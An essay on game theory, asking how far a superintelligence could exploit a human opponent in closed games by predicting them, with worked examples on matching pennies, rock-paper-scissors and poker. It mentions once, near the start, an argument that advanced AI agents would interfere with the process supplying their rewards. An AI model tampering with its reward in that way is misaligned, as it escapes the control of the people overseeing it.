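# How far a superintelligence could exploit one human opponent in a closed game by predicting them

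## What a prediction of the opponent can and cannot add

Opponent modelling means predicting what a particular opponent will do in a game and choosing moves to suit the prediction. Human chess and poker players do it all the time, but the programs that beat the best of them have mostly done without it. Libratus, which defeated top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, took what *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) calls a game-theoretic approach. It tried to play as closely as it could to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

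A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than any human at practically every kind of thinking, would presumably play better than anyone. It might also predict one particular human far better than another human could, using old games, writings and the last few moves. How much the prediction would add to its playing strength is easiest to settle in a closed game, where only the legal moves count. The machine cannot threaten or bribe the human, look at hidden cards or change the rules, so it can win only by choosing moves.

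### Two answers

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that advanced AI agents would probably interfere with the process that supplies their rewards. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, quotes one of their premises: a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal opponent at a game, "if winning is possible". Humans are suboptimal at nearly every nontrivial game, so on this view a superintelligence would probably beat a human opponent at any such game it could win.

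The other answer is that rules and starting positions limit what intelligence can do. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the science newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, describes a chess game in which a machine a hundred times smarter than a human starts with only its king and pawns. The writer, who says he is not a practised player, expects to beat it easily. He expects much the same result in the strategy game StarCraft if great human players get a thirty-second head start. Both are thought experiments, but the chess prediction at least is hard to dispute.

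The two answers look opposed. Whether they are depends on what "if winning is possible" covers, and game theory has exact terms for that.

### Value, best response, exploitability

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A strategy gives the probability of each legal move in every situation a player can meet, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. Everybody has a strategy in this sense, even people who have never thought about one, because their habits determine these probabilities.

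John von Neumann's minimax theorem, on which the rest depends, concerns two-player zero-sum games. Write u(x, y) for the machine's average payoff when the machine plays strategy x and the human plays strategy y. The theorem states that there is a single number v with

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = v = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

On the left, the machine picks the strategy with the best worst case, which guarantees it at least v whatever the human does. On the right, the human picks the strategy that minimizes the most the machine can get, which guarantees that the machine gets no more than v. The number v is the value of the game to the machine, and a strategy that secures either player's guarantee is an equilibrium strategy. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given opponent strategy, regardless of how it would do against others.

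Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) shows how little a machine may be able to win from a human. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the game's value is 0, meaning that either side can guarantee at least a draw. A human needs only a little care to do so. Moving second, they answer a corner or edge opening by taking the centre, and a centre opening by taking a corner. After that they complete a line when they can, block when the opponent threatens one, and watch for a few traps. In the best-known trap, the machine takes a corner, the human takes the centre, and the machine takes the opposite corner. If the human then takes a third corner, the machine has to block a diagonal, and its blocking move threatens two lines at once. If the human takes an edge square instead, the two sides block each other until the board is full and the game is drawn.

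Anyone who knows that handful of replies in noughts and crosses cannot lose, whoever the opponent is. A superintelligence that could predict every reply perfectly would only know in advance that the game will end in a draw. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, allows for such cases. Its article *Advanced agent properties* describes the top grade of machine as "strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal", and no player can do better than optimal play in noughts and crosses. Another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, discusses the idea that a less intelligent agent cannot foresee a more intelligent one's exact moves, and limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play.

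### The ceiling

Suppose the human plays some strategy y, good or bad. A machine that plays a best response to it earns the maximum of u(x, y) over all x. By the right-hand side of the theorem this is never less than v. The surplus is the human's exploitability:

e(y) = [max over x of u(x, y)] − v, which is zero or more.

The most that anyone can win from this human, on average, is therefore v + e(y). The rules and the starting position determine v, and the human's own play determines e(y). Neither depends on the machine, so a more capable machine can get closer to this maximum but cannot raise it. If the human plays an equilibrium strategy, e(y) is zero and no machine can average more than v.

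However, e(y) is easy to underestimate. Someone who repeatedly plays rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move a third of the time, as they would at equilibrium, yet an opponent who notices the order wins every round. A strategy includes how each move depends on past moves, so exploitability calculated from move frequencies alone is only a lower bound. A superintelligence might well find regularities in human play that nobody has looked for. Its winnings would then be closer to the maximum, e(y), which everyone had underestimated.

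This ceiling mostly resolves the disagreement between the two answers. By "suboptimal", Cohen, Hutter and Osborne in effect mean that e(y) is above zero. In a fair game v is zero, so for every suboptimal human there is a strategy that beats them on average, and the premise is then a claim that an advanced agent will find it. The king-and-pawns game differs in v, which, scored as above, is surely −1 for the machine, a certain loss against optimal play. To come out ahead on average, the machine would need a human with an exploitability greater than 1, someone who loses more often than they win from a crushing position. The outcome is less clear for milder handicaps, on which odds chess supplies evidence.

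There remains the word "find". A best response is a response to something, and the machine has to know what.

### Mistakes that any sound player punishes, and mistakes that need a model

Some of a human's exploitability falls to any competent opponent. Leave two noughts in a row unblocked and a stranger will complete the line. Other mistakes go unpunished unless the opponent expects them. To separate the two, let x* be an equilibrium strategy for the machine, one that assumes nothing about who the opponent is. Then

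e(y) = [u(x*, y) − v] + [max over x of u(x, y) − u(x*, y)].

The first bracket is the amount equilibrium play earns above the value of the game because the human makes mistakes. The second is the additional amount that equilibrium play fails to win from the human, which is the most an opponent model can add. An opponent model predicts how likely the human is to take each action in each situation. In practice, using one may gain the machine some or all of that additional amount, or leave it earning less than equilibrium play would.

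Specialists in poker programs make much the same distinction. Jeary and Turrini summarise work by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm in which an opponent's strategy counts as a "gift" if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy. A gift makes the first bracket positive when played against that equilibrium strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the whole of e(y) as the best-response gain and write that an equilibrium strategy forfeits "up to" that amount, since equilibrium play sometimes wins part of it anyway.

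A small invented game illustrates the brackets with numbers. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, "blank", which loses to the other three and ties with itself. A win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The game is symmetrical, so its value is 0, and equilibrium play is to choose at random among rock, paper and scissors and never play blank. In this example, the human plays blank 10% of the time, rock 45%, and paper and scissors 22.5% each, with no pattern from round to round.

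| The machine's strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Rock, paper or scissors at random | 0.10 |
| Always rock | 0.10 |
| Always paper | 0.325 |
| Always scissors | −0.125 |

Random play breaks even against the human's rocks, papers and scissors and wins whenever the human plays blank, so its expected score is 0.10. Always playing paper beats rock (0.45) and blank (0.10), ties with paper, and loses to scissors (0.225), for an expected score of 0.325. No strategy does better, so 0.325 is the human's exploitability. Any sound player would get 0.10 of that, and modelling the human adds the other 0.225.

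In the bottom row, a machine that wrongly believed the human favoured paper would play scissors and lose 0.125 a round, when it could have earned 0.10 with no beliefs about the human. More generally, McCracken and Bowling noted in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that many programs that model opponents can do arbitrarily badly against one they fail to model.

In equilibrium, a player mixes several moves only if each has the same average score against an equilibrium opponent; otherwise they would drop the worse ones. A human who uses those moves in the wrong proportions, such as by playing too much rock, therefore loses nothing on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix at random. Each blank does lower the human's average score, because blank is outside the equilibrium mix and does worse against that opponent than the moves in it.

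In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) built opponents whose only mistake is to mix actions in the wrong proportions, though they built them for another purpose. They used Leduc hold'em, a two-player poker game with six cards, which is small enough for a computer to calculate equilibrium play and best responses almost exactly. Wherever the equilibrium strategy mixes between actions, they shifted its probabilities towards calling, folding or raising. They left it unchanged wherever it prescribes a single action. The twelve resulting opponents had exploitabilities from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a standard unit of stake in poker). Equilibrium play against them earned between −0.047 and +0.041 big blinds a hand, which is about zero once the luck of the cards is allowed for. Practically all of the exploitability was therefore available only to a player who departed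 from equilibrium play.

The program that Caen and colleagues trained to model and exploit these opponents earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play across the twelve. The opponents' average exploitability was about 0.46, so the program captured a little under a quarter of the possible gain. Most of its average gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Against a mild over-caller, it did worse than equilibrium play by 0.171. The opponents were scripts, so the experiment shows that large mistakes of this kind can exist and how a present-day program fares against them, but not how common they are in people. Li and Huang, however, write that small deviations spread over many decisions arise naturally in human play.

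A game may have several equilibrium strategies, and they need not earn the same against a human who errs. In noughts and crosses, every opening move guarantees at least a draw with correct play. After a corner opening, seven of the eight replies lose (all but the centre), compared with four after a centre opening (all but the corners), so the corner is better against someone who replies at random. A machine that assumed nothing about its opponent would have no reason to prefer the corner.

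The larger difficulty is that nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for the great games, except checkers, which researchers proved in 2007 is a draw with best play on both sides. Chess has about 10^43 positions by the estimate that Jeary and Turrini cite, and two-player no-limit hold'em has 10^161 decision points. In games of that size, the baseline has to be general strength, which is how well a player does when it assumes nothing about who the opponent is, as measured with a strong program. Such programs are not perfect, so the boundary between the brackets is somewhat imprecise.

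### Knowing people and knowing this person

An opponent model can describe a population, such as all chess players of one rating, or a specific person. In practice, a model of a specific person usually starts as a population model. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), opponent-modelling programs typically use databases of past play to form a first guess at the opponent's strategy, then revise it as they watch the opponent act. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) likewise allows the starting guess to be a region around a "population mean" taken from historical data.

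The gain from modelling therefore divides again, into what a model of people in general provides and what a model of the individual adds. A superintelligence's special knowledge of one human accounts only for the second part. In the game with the blank, if people in general lean towards rock in the proportions given above, a machine with only a population model plays paper against a typical person. It gains the full 0.325, so an individual model of that person, however detailed, adds nothing.

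An unusual opponent might play blank 10% of the time, scissors 45%, and rock and paper 22.5% each. Paper, the population model's choice, now loses an average of 0.125 a round, so the population model does worse than no model. Rock gains 0.325, so the individual model gains 0.45 a round more than the population model and 0.225 more than no model. The same pattern holds for noughts-and-crosses openings. A beginner who has learnt only to take the centre when it is free, and otherwise picks a square at random, always answers a corner opening correctly but gets a centre opening wrong half the time.

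In a closed game, a model of an individual opponent helps only to the extent that the person differs from similar players in ways that change the best reply. Predicting their other quirks, even perfectly, gives the machine no advantage.

A human may of course try not to be predictable. Ismail makes this an explicit assumption, which he calls Strategic Unpredictability: whatever strategy the machine predicts, the human is free to choose another. He needs it for a proof that no machine can be superhuman in every two-person game if the human is also rational and can read the machine's strategy. As a logical possibility the freedom is plain enough. It protects a player less than it might seem to, because a person who suspects a trap and swings from rock to scissors has only exchanged one exploitable strategy for another. What brings e(y) down to zero is equilibrium play, and in most games people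 cannot manage that by deciding to. (Prediction in both directions at once raises a difficulty of its own, which Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, notes in passing: two players cannot in general both be rational and both predict each other correctly.)

The size of each share in real games has to be measured, and different games isolate different parts of the question. In matching pennies, random play wins nothing on average against any opponent, so all of the machine's winnings come from prediction, and the payoffs determine how much a given accuracy is worth. Rock-paper-scissors adds an opponent who also tries to predict the machine. Poker tests whether a player can profit from a model of the opponent without becoming exploitable in turn. Chess at material odds starts the machine in a losing position and compares a model of human error with pure strength. Individual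 players' chess records show how much a model of one player improves on a model of players in general. In Go, the weaker side studied the stronger one.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are not zero-sum. The human no longer gains by lowering the machine's payoff, so v is no longer a natural baseline, and the machine may do well without the human doing badly. The prisoner's dilemma tests whether a machine can steer a human who learns from its moves, and Chicken tests whether a human can do better by being easy to predict.

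## Matching pennies: turning accuracy into winnings

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which predicting the opponent helps. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, then both reveal them. Here the machine wins a penny from the human if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. The equilibrium strategy for either player is to choose heads or tails with equal probability in every round, regardless of earlier rounds. That strategy wins nothing on average, even against someone who always shows heads, so the machine has to predict its opponent to come out ahead on average.

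Suppose the machine guesses the human's coin correctly with probability p. It wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff per round is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A machine that predicts correctly half the time breaks even on average, and one that always predicts correctly wins a penny a round. Between 50% and 100% accuracy, each extra percentage point adds an average of two hundredths of a penny a round.

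An edge of that size takes a while to show. Over n rounds the machine's expected lead is n(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to n. The standard deviation of the lead, the usual measure of how far luck moves a total, is 2√(np(1 − p)), which grows only with the square root of n. If p stays the same and the rounds are independent, the machine is ahead with about 97.5% probability once its expected lead is 1.96 standard deviations, which happens at

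n = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)².

| Accuracy p | Average winnings per round | Rounds needed to be ahead with about 97.5% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | about 9,600 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | about 380 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | about 92 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | about 20 |

Halving a small edge roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. In a single round, the predictor's chance of winning is p, so a machine with 60% accuracy loses two times in five, however intelligent it is. It also has no earlier rounds to learn from, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from knowledge of people in general or from having studied this person beforehand.

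### The guessing machines

David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to play this game at Bell Laboratories in the 1950s, using relays (electrically operated switches) as memory. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues reconstructed both machines in software in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020).

Hagelbarger's machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether it won the round before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won the last round. For each situation it keeps a counter, which goes up by one whenever repeating its last choice would have won and down by one whenever switching would have. The counter stays between −3 and +3, so old results soon stop affecting it. The machine also records whether it won the last two times it was in that situation. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If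 it won once, it follows the counter with probability 3/4. If it lost both times, it chooses at random.

Suppose the machine has just lost twice, with a switch in between. The last four times this happened, switching would have won three times and repeating once, so the counter is at −2, which favors switching. Whether the machine follows the counter depends on its results in the last two of those four cases.

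Shannon's machine uses the same eight situations but describes them from the human's side, and it stores only whether the human repeated or switched the last two times each came up. If the human did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise it predicts at random. This design took about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes a version in which the human moves a lever left or right after the machine has made a hidden prediction.

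The two machines also played each other, with a third machine as umpire, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result with their copies, where Shannon's machine won by an average of 112.8 to 87.2 over ten games of 200 rounds. A machine that bets on patterns also produces patterns, which matters when its opponent is trying to predict it too (covered in the section on rock-paper-scissors).

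*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people. That is 53.3%, or an average gain of about 0.065 pennies a round. Luck is a poor explanation, because random guessing would come within about 100 of the expected 4,898 wins 95% of the time, and the machine won 320 more than expected. Still, at that accuracy it would need around 900 rounds to be reliably ahead of a person, so many people who played for only a few minutes must have finished ahead.

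Later programs did better. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes one he wrote for a class at Berkeley. People typed "f" or "d" as they liked, and the program guessed the next key from patterns in the earlier ones. It was right about 70% of the time, and between 70% and 80% when he challenged people to beat it. Aaronson could not beat it himself, though he knew exactly how it worked. In principle he could have worked out each guess and pressed the other key, but he would have had to keep all of the program's counts in his head.

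Adam Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle* describes a web version that looks at the last four keys the person pressed. It finds every earlier time they pressed the same four in the same order, counts which key came next, and guesses the more common one. Pearce also gives a typical accuracy of around 70%. Both figures are informal and come without a count of people or key presses. Pearce asks visitors to press the keys as fast as they can, which leaves little time to think, whereas Hagelbarger's opponents played a game round by round. Hagelbarger's machine also guessed at random whenever it had been doing badly, which pulled its average towards 50%.

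Tian and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. Thirty volunteers each played two games of 150 rounds, one against a predicting program and one against a program that chose at random. They did not know that the opponents differed, and the order varied. The random program's winnings stayed close to zero, while the predicting program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. Because the same people played both programs, the comparison indicates that the predicting program's entire advantage came from prediction.

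Beating nine people in ten takes guessing only slightly better than chance. A guesser who is right 55% or 56% of the time is ahead after 150 rounds in about nine games out of ten.

Their program models how people reason about the machine's next choice. In this version, the human tries to match the machine. A "level-0" human expects the machine to repeat its last choice, and so copies it. A "level-1" human expects the machine to assume the human will repeat their own last choice and to pick the opposite side, so the human switches. Higher levels add more second-guessing, but with only two moves, the pattern repeats after four levels, and after any given round those four levels lead to only two different moves. The program therefore needs to estimate only four probabilities for each person, which are how likely they are to stick with each of the two kinds of reasoning after a win and after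 a loss. It updates these estimates after every round.

To be harder to predict, the program also chose each side roughly in proportion to that side's estimated chance of winning, which reduced its profit considerably. If heads has a 60% chance of winning and the program guesses heads 60% of the time, it is right in only 52% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always guessed heads, it would be right in 60%.

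### Why a few counters are enough

People find it very hard to produce a random sequence. As Aaronson remarks, they alternate too often, and their next choice tends to depend on what has just happened to them. These departures from randomness are large and simple, so a program can detect them without a theory of how the person thinks.

The payoffs also make the job easier, because the machine only has to know which choice is more likely in a given situation, not its exact probability. Suppose someone switches 70% of the time after losing twice in a row. If the machine counts their choices on eleven such occasions, it has a 92% chance of seeing more switches than stays. An estimate of 58% or 85% leads to the same guess as the correct figure, and so wins the same amount.

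With only eight situations to keep track of, eleven occasions come round quickly, since a 150-round game gives an average of about nineteen visits to each. Longer patterns are another matter. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, so a person will hardly ever repeat one in an evening's play. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor that searches the whole history for the longest useful match, and in ten 200-round games against the copy of Shannon's machine it never found one of more than five rounds. It lost three of those games at the 50-round mark but had won all ten by the end. (They tried it on people too, and say that it usually won, but regard the results as too few to report.)

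This leaves some room for a superintelligence. It could start with a good idea of which long patterns people are likely to follow, and recognise one after a few rounds instead of a few hundred. The experiments do not show how much accuracy that would add, or how much of a program's accuracy comes from habits most people share rather than from the individual's own. Aaronson's and Pearce's programs learn only from the current player. But alternating too often is such a common habit that a model of people in general could presumably exploit it in the second round, without knowing anything about this player's own habits.

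### Where knowing more stops helping

Suppose a person's choices are independent draws, with a 60% chance of heads each time. If the machine guesses heads with probability g, it is right with probability 0.6g + 0.4(1 − g), which is at most 0.6. The machine can learn the 60% figure from the person's childhood, old letters and past games, but it can't exceed 60% accuracy without information about how the particular draw will come out.

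Counting the person's past choices soon works as well as knowing their bias in advance. Suppose a program starts with no information and always guesses whichever side has come up more often, choosing at random when they are level. The lead of heads over tails fluctuates but grows by an average of 0.2 a round. Over an endless game, it spends an average of 5 rounds at zero, including the start, and 10 rounds below zero. The program guesses tails in half of the rounds at zero and all of those below, or 12.5 times on average. Each of these guesses costs an average of 0.40 pennies, because guessing tails loses 0.20 on average where guessing heads would have won 0.20. Knowing the person's bias in advance would therefore gain a machine at most 5 pennies on average over this program, however long the game lasts.

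For any bias p, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/(2p − 1) pennies. At 55/45 the limit is 10. If the person has a separate 60/40 habit in each of Hagelbarger's eight situations, the program has to learn all eight habits and the limit rises to 40 pennies. That sum is fixed, so it is trivial in a long game but matters much more in a short one. In the first round, for example, the machine that is given the bias wins 0.20 pennies on average, and the counting program wins nothing on average.

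Real people are less consistent than this. They change their habits, get bored and notice that they are losing, so a program that counts never quite finishes learning. A machine that understood the person better might follow the changes faster. But once a machine has found all the regularity there is, better general knowledge of the person won't help it win more. To do that, it would have to predict the draw itself, meaning whatever happens in the person's head just before they choose.

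### Predicting the draw itself

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits prediction, however intelligent the predictor. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially with time. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because no measurement is perfectly precise, and at the scale of atoms, heat and quantum effects add noise that no instrument can remove.

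The research group AI Impacts works out an example with a ball bouncing between three discs in an idealised pinball machine. With discs of 2 cm radius and gaps of 5 cm, an error in the ball's position grows about fivefold at every bounce. An error the size of an atom becomes 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, larger than the radius of a disc, and from then on nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Measuring the ball's position five times as precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce.

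It is much less certain that brains are like this. Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. The atomic noise might grow until it changes what a person does, or some steadier level of organisation in between might smooth it out. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, but they describe the question as partly unsolved. Aaronson says in his lecture that the information that determines a choice might be in things like the strengths of the connections between neurons, which one could presumably copy, or in microscopic details that one could not. He considers this a question for experiment.

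Even if Heninger and Johnson are right, a predictor can profit from partial accuracy. Suppose unpredictable physical noise determines the opponent's choice in six rounds out of ten, and the machine predicts the other four perfectly. It is right 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) and wins an average of 0.40 a round. Chaos in the brain would keep p below 1, but the machine profits whenever p is above 0.5. Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable when the details are not, and in matching pennies even rough knowledge of the statistics of an opponent's choices is profitable.

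The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* describes experiments in which researchers used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to predict which of two options people would choose. They were right 55–60% of the time, up to 7 seconds before people reported being aware of having decided and up to 8 seconds before they moved. The earliest signals came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. Scans taken that far ahead evidently provide little information about the choice. At matching pennies, this accuracy would win 0.10 to 0.20 a round, less than Aaronson's program would win by counting key presses, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

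Predictions are more accurate when they use signals recorded inside the skull, closer to the moment of action. In 2012 Ueli Maoz and colleagues published an experiment in which epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons played matching pennies by raising a hand. In live games with two patients, half a second before the signal to move, a system predicted which hand they would raise and was right in 68% of trials. An improved version, tested later on recordings from seven patients, averaged 83%. At that accuracy a player would win an average of 0.66 a round.

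In a closed game the machine cannot read the opponent's brain during play, because that is a form of peeking. The experiments suggest that a good part of the choice is settled shortly before the movement, but the machine would have to infer it from the person's past choices, and nobody has shown how much of it can be inferred that way.

### Tossing a coin instead

The human can defend completely by tossing a fair coin out of the machine's sight and playing whatever comes up. The machine's accuracy is then 50% and its average winnings are zero, even if it has a perfect model of the person's mind, because the coin determines the choice. In the terms of the previous section, the human's exploitability is zero.

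Even a biased coin works if the player uses a method that goes back to von Neumann. The player tosses it twice, plays heads if it lands heads then tails, plays tails if it lands tails then heads, and starts again if both tosses agree. The two orders are equally likely whatever the coin's bias, provided that the tosses are independent. The player still has to obey the result, because tossing again when heads has come up three times in a row would let their own habits influence the choice.

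Using the coin in only some rounds reduces the machine's winnings proportionately. If the machine predicts a person's own choices with 70% accuracy, and the person uses the coin in half of the rounds, the machine's overall accuracy drops to 60% and its average winnings fall from 0.40 to 0.20 a round. Sequences that only look random are riskier than coin flips. A player who memorised the digits of pi, and played heads for odd digits and tails for even ones, would probably defeat a counting program for a long time, but a superintelligence might recognise the digits after a few dozen rounds and win every round after that.

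The program predicted the key presses of one of Aaronson's students exactly half the time, even though he didn't use a coin. When Aaronson asked for his secret, he replied that he "just used his free will". His score shows that his presses had no pattern of the kind that one crude program looked for, but it doesn't show that they were random.

Professional athletes play something close to matching pennies, and they have to randomize in their heads. A tennis server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. If both are playing an equilibrium strategy, the server should win the same share of points in each direction, because otherwise the server would win more by using the better direction more often. Earlier serves should also not help the receiver predict the next one.

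Mark Walker and John Wooders tested both predictions in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), using ten matches between top players, which they divided into 40 series of points by server and side of the court. Servers won about the same share of points in each direction, as the theory requires. However, they switched direction too often for their choices to be random, the same mistake that Aaronson's typists made. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later studied nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. They found that the shares of points won fitted the theory very closely for men and somewhat less well for women, and that higher-ranked players came closer to it.

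Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), studied 1,417 penalty kicks in football and found that players scored equally often with each choice and that their past choices did not help to predict the next one. This may be partly because penalties usually come days or weeks apart, so a kicker is less tempted to balance the last kick by switching sides than a tennis server, who chooses again within a minute.

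The kickers may still have been predictable. Palacios-Huerta tested individual players who had taken or faced at least 30 penalties, but it takes about 92 kicks to reliably detect a pattern that lets a goalkeeper guess right 60% of the time, so a test on one player's record could easily miss it. A superintelligence might know better which patterns to look for, but with only the same few dozen kicks to learn from, it often could not tell a real habit from chance.

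## Rock-paper-scissors: when both players predict each other

A player who picks rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average against anyone, as a coin-tosser does in matching pennies. To do better, a player has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves and exploit it. This creates a pattern in the player's own moves, which the opponent can look for, so a predictor's winnings depend partly on whether the opponent notices it.

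### Patterns people notice and patterns they miss

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024) tested which patterns people can detect, using 129,087 choices from 411 people. Each person played 300 rounds against one of 15 computer programs, or bots. They knew the opponent would stay the same, but they did not know what it was.

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds and picked one of the other two moves in the rest. For four of them, the rule depended on a single earlier move. One bot played whatever would beat its own last move, so it mostly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and another copied the person's last move. The rules for two harder bots also depended on the result of the last round. One of these repeated its move after a win, switched to the move that beats it after a loss, and to the move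 that loses to it after a tie. The hardest bot's rule also depended on how it had switched the time before, so it covered nine situations.

Someone who knew a bot's rule could win 90% of the rounds, and someone guessing would win 33%. Against the four easy bots, people won between 59% and 67% on average, which is roughly half of the possible improvement over guessing. Against the two harder ones, they won 41% and 40%. This small gain over guessing appeared only in the last 100 rounds, and nearly all of it came in rounds that followed a tie, so people had apparently learned one part of the rule and missed the rest. Against the hardest bot, they won 34%, indistinguishable from guessing.

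The hard part seems to be thinking of the right rule. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model agent against the same seven bots. The agent proposes hypotheses about its opponent and tests them. On its own, it did well against mostly the same bots that people did well against, and struggled with mostly the same ones. When Cross and colleagues described the bots' strategies to it in words, it easily found winning replies to six of the seven, with win rates above 80%.

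### Programs that predict people

The other eight bots adapted to the person instead of following a fixed rule. Each counted one kind of pattern in the person's moves, predicted the most common continuation and played the move that beats it. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) compares these bots by how many counts they kept. A bot with three counts might record only how often the person repeated a move, switched to the one that beats it or switched to the one that loses to it. With nine counts, a bot could record the same thing separately after wins, losses and ties. With 27, it could record what the person played after each of the nine possible pairs of earlier moves.

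| Counts kept | Number of bots | Results over 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Both lost on average, finishing behind 39 of 47 people |
| 9 | 3 | Two roughly broke even and one lost |
| 27 | 3 | All won on average; the best two finished level with or behind only 8 of 46 people |

People outwitted three of the eight bots, despite the paper's title. The average margins ranged from about 50 more wins for the people to about 50 more for the bot, or roughly 0.17 wins a round either way. The 27-count bots won because people could not stop following the more complicated patterns, even while losing to an opponent that exploited those patterns.

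Beating a simple bot does not require understanding it. Brockbank and Vul simulated 1,000 players who always made the same kind of switch, such as always moving to whatever beats their last move, against a bot that looked for patterns in how people reply to its own last move. About 36% of the simulated players won 0.2 a round, most of the others broke even, and about 10% lost every round. A real person could therefore do well by trying a habit, keeping it if it wins and dropping it if it loses. (The simulations did not explain how people beat the other three-count bot.)

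Records of old games can make people look more exploitable than they are. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2020), Brockbank and Vul had 58 pairs of people play each other for 300 rounds. They calculated from those games that an opponent using one of the eight kinds of pattern would have finished about 40 to 90 wins ahead, depending on the kind. The live bots that used the same patterns averaged between 50 wins behind and 50 wins ahead.

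Part of that gap is probably hindsight. If an opponent could sort a truly random player's 300 moves into nine situations after the game and choose the best reply for each, it would appear to win by about 44 on average because of chance patterns. The gap also arises partly because people change their play when they start losing. The records were still a good guide to which patterns were worth using, since the correlation between the calculated margins and the bots' actual margins was 0.96. A superintelligence that had studied someone's old games would know which patterns to look for, but it should expect to win by less than the records suggest.

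A program can respond to these changes by switching predictors. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020) describes one that runs several predictors at once, each using a different number of past moves. Before each move, it selects the predictor that has done best recently, for example over the last five or ten rounds. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 people and beat more than 95% of them.

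ScienceAlert's *Scientists reveal a clever trick to help win rock paper scissors* reports that most players had a clear bias in 480-round games between two people. But as in matching pennies, the programs started with no information about people, so their results do not show how much knowing such biases in advance would help.

### Language models in the same games

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play Brockbank and Vul's games in late 2025. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots. Before every move, the model received the rules and a list of all earlier rounds, whereas the human players had to rely on memory.

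Against the seven bots with fixed rules, the results were as follows.

| Bots | People's average win rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easy | 59–67% | Higher than people overall | Well above 33% |
| Two harder | 40–41% | Clearly higher than people | Close to 33% |
| Hardest | 34% | Close to 33% | Close to 33% |

Much of the three stronger models' advantage came from finding the bots' rules sooner than people did. People who had enough rounds ended up with similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, the smaller open model, did worse as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect it could not make use of a long history.

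All the players did worse against the eight predicting bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds against the hardest two, which means the bots were exploiting them. The three stronger models won slightly more than a third against those two, so they largely avoided patterns the bots could detect but gained little from predicting the bots.

To find out how the players might be choosing their moves, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. Here the score rewarded programs for being short and for accurately predicting a player's next move. For each player, the researchers then examined the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

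All five programs learn which moves have worked well and count the opponent's moves to predict the next one. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B count only how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors, which takes three numbers. Those for the two Gemini models count which move follows which, using nine numbers, and the one for GPT 5.1 counts what follows each pair of moves, using 27.

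Tracking only how often a bot plays each move would not reveal that it cycles through them, since it plays each equally often. Yet people easily beat such a bot, probably because the other half of the human program learns which move works best after each combination of the two players' last moves. It can learn to play scissors after the bot plays rock without predicting that the bot will play paper next.

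These programs are just possible explanations. The one for people also describes an average, so it doesn't show how much individuals differ. Wang and colleagues expect expert players to model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

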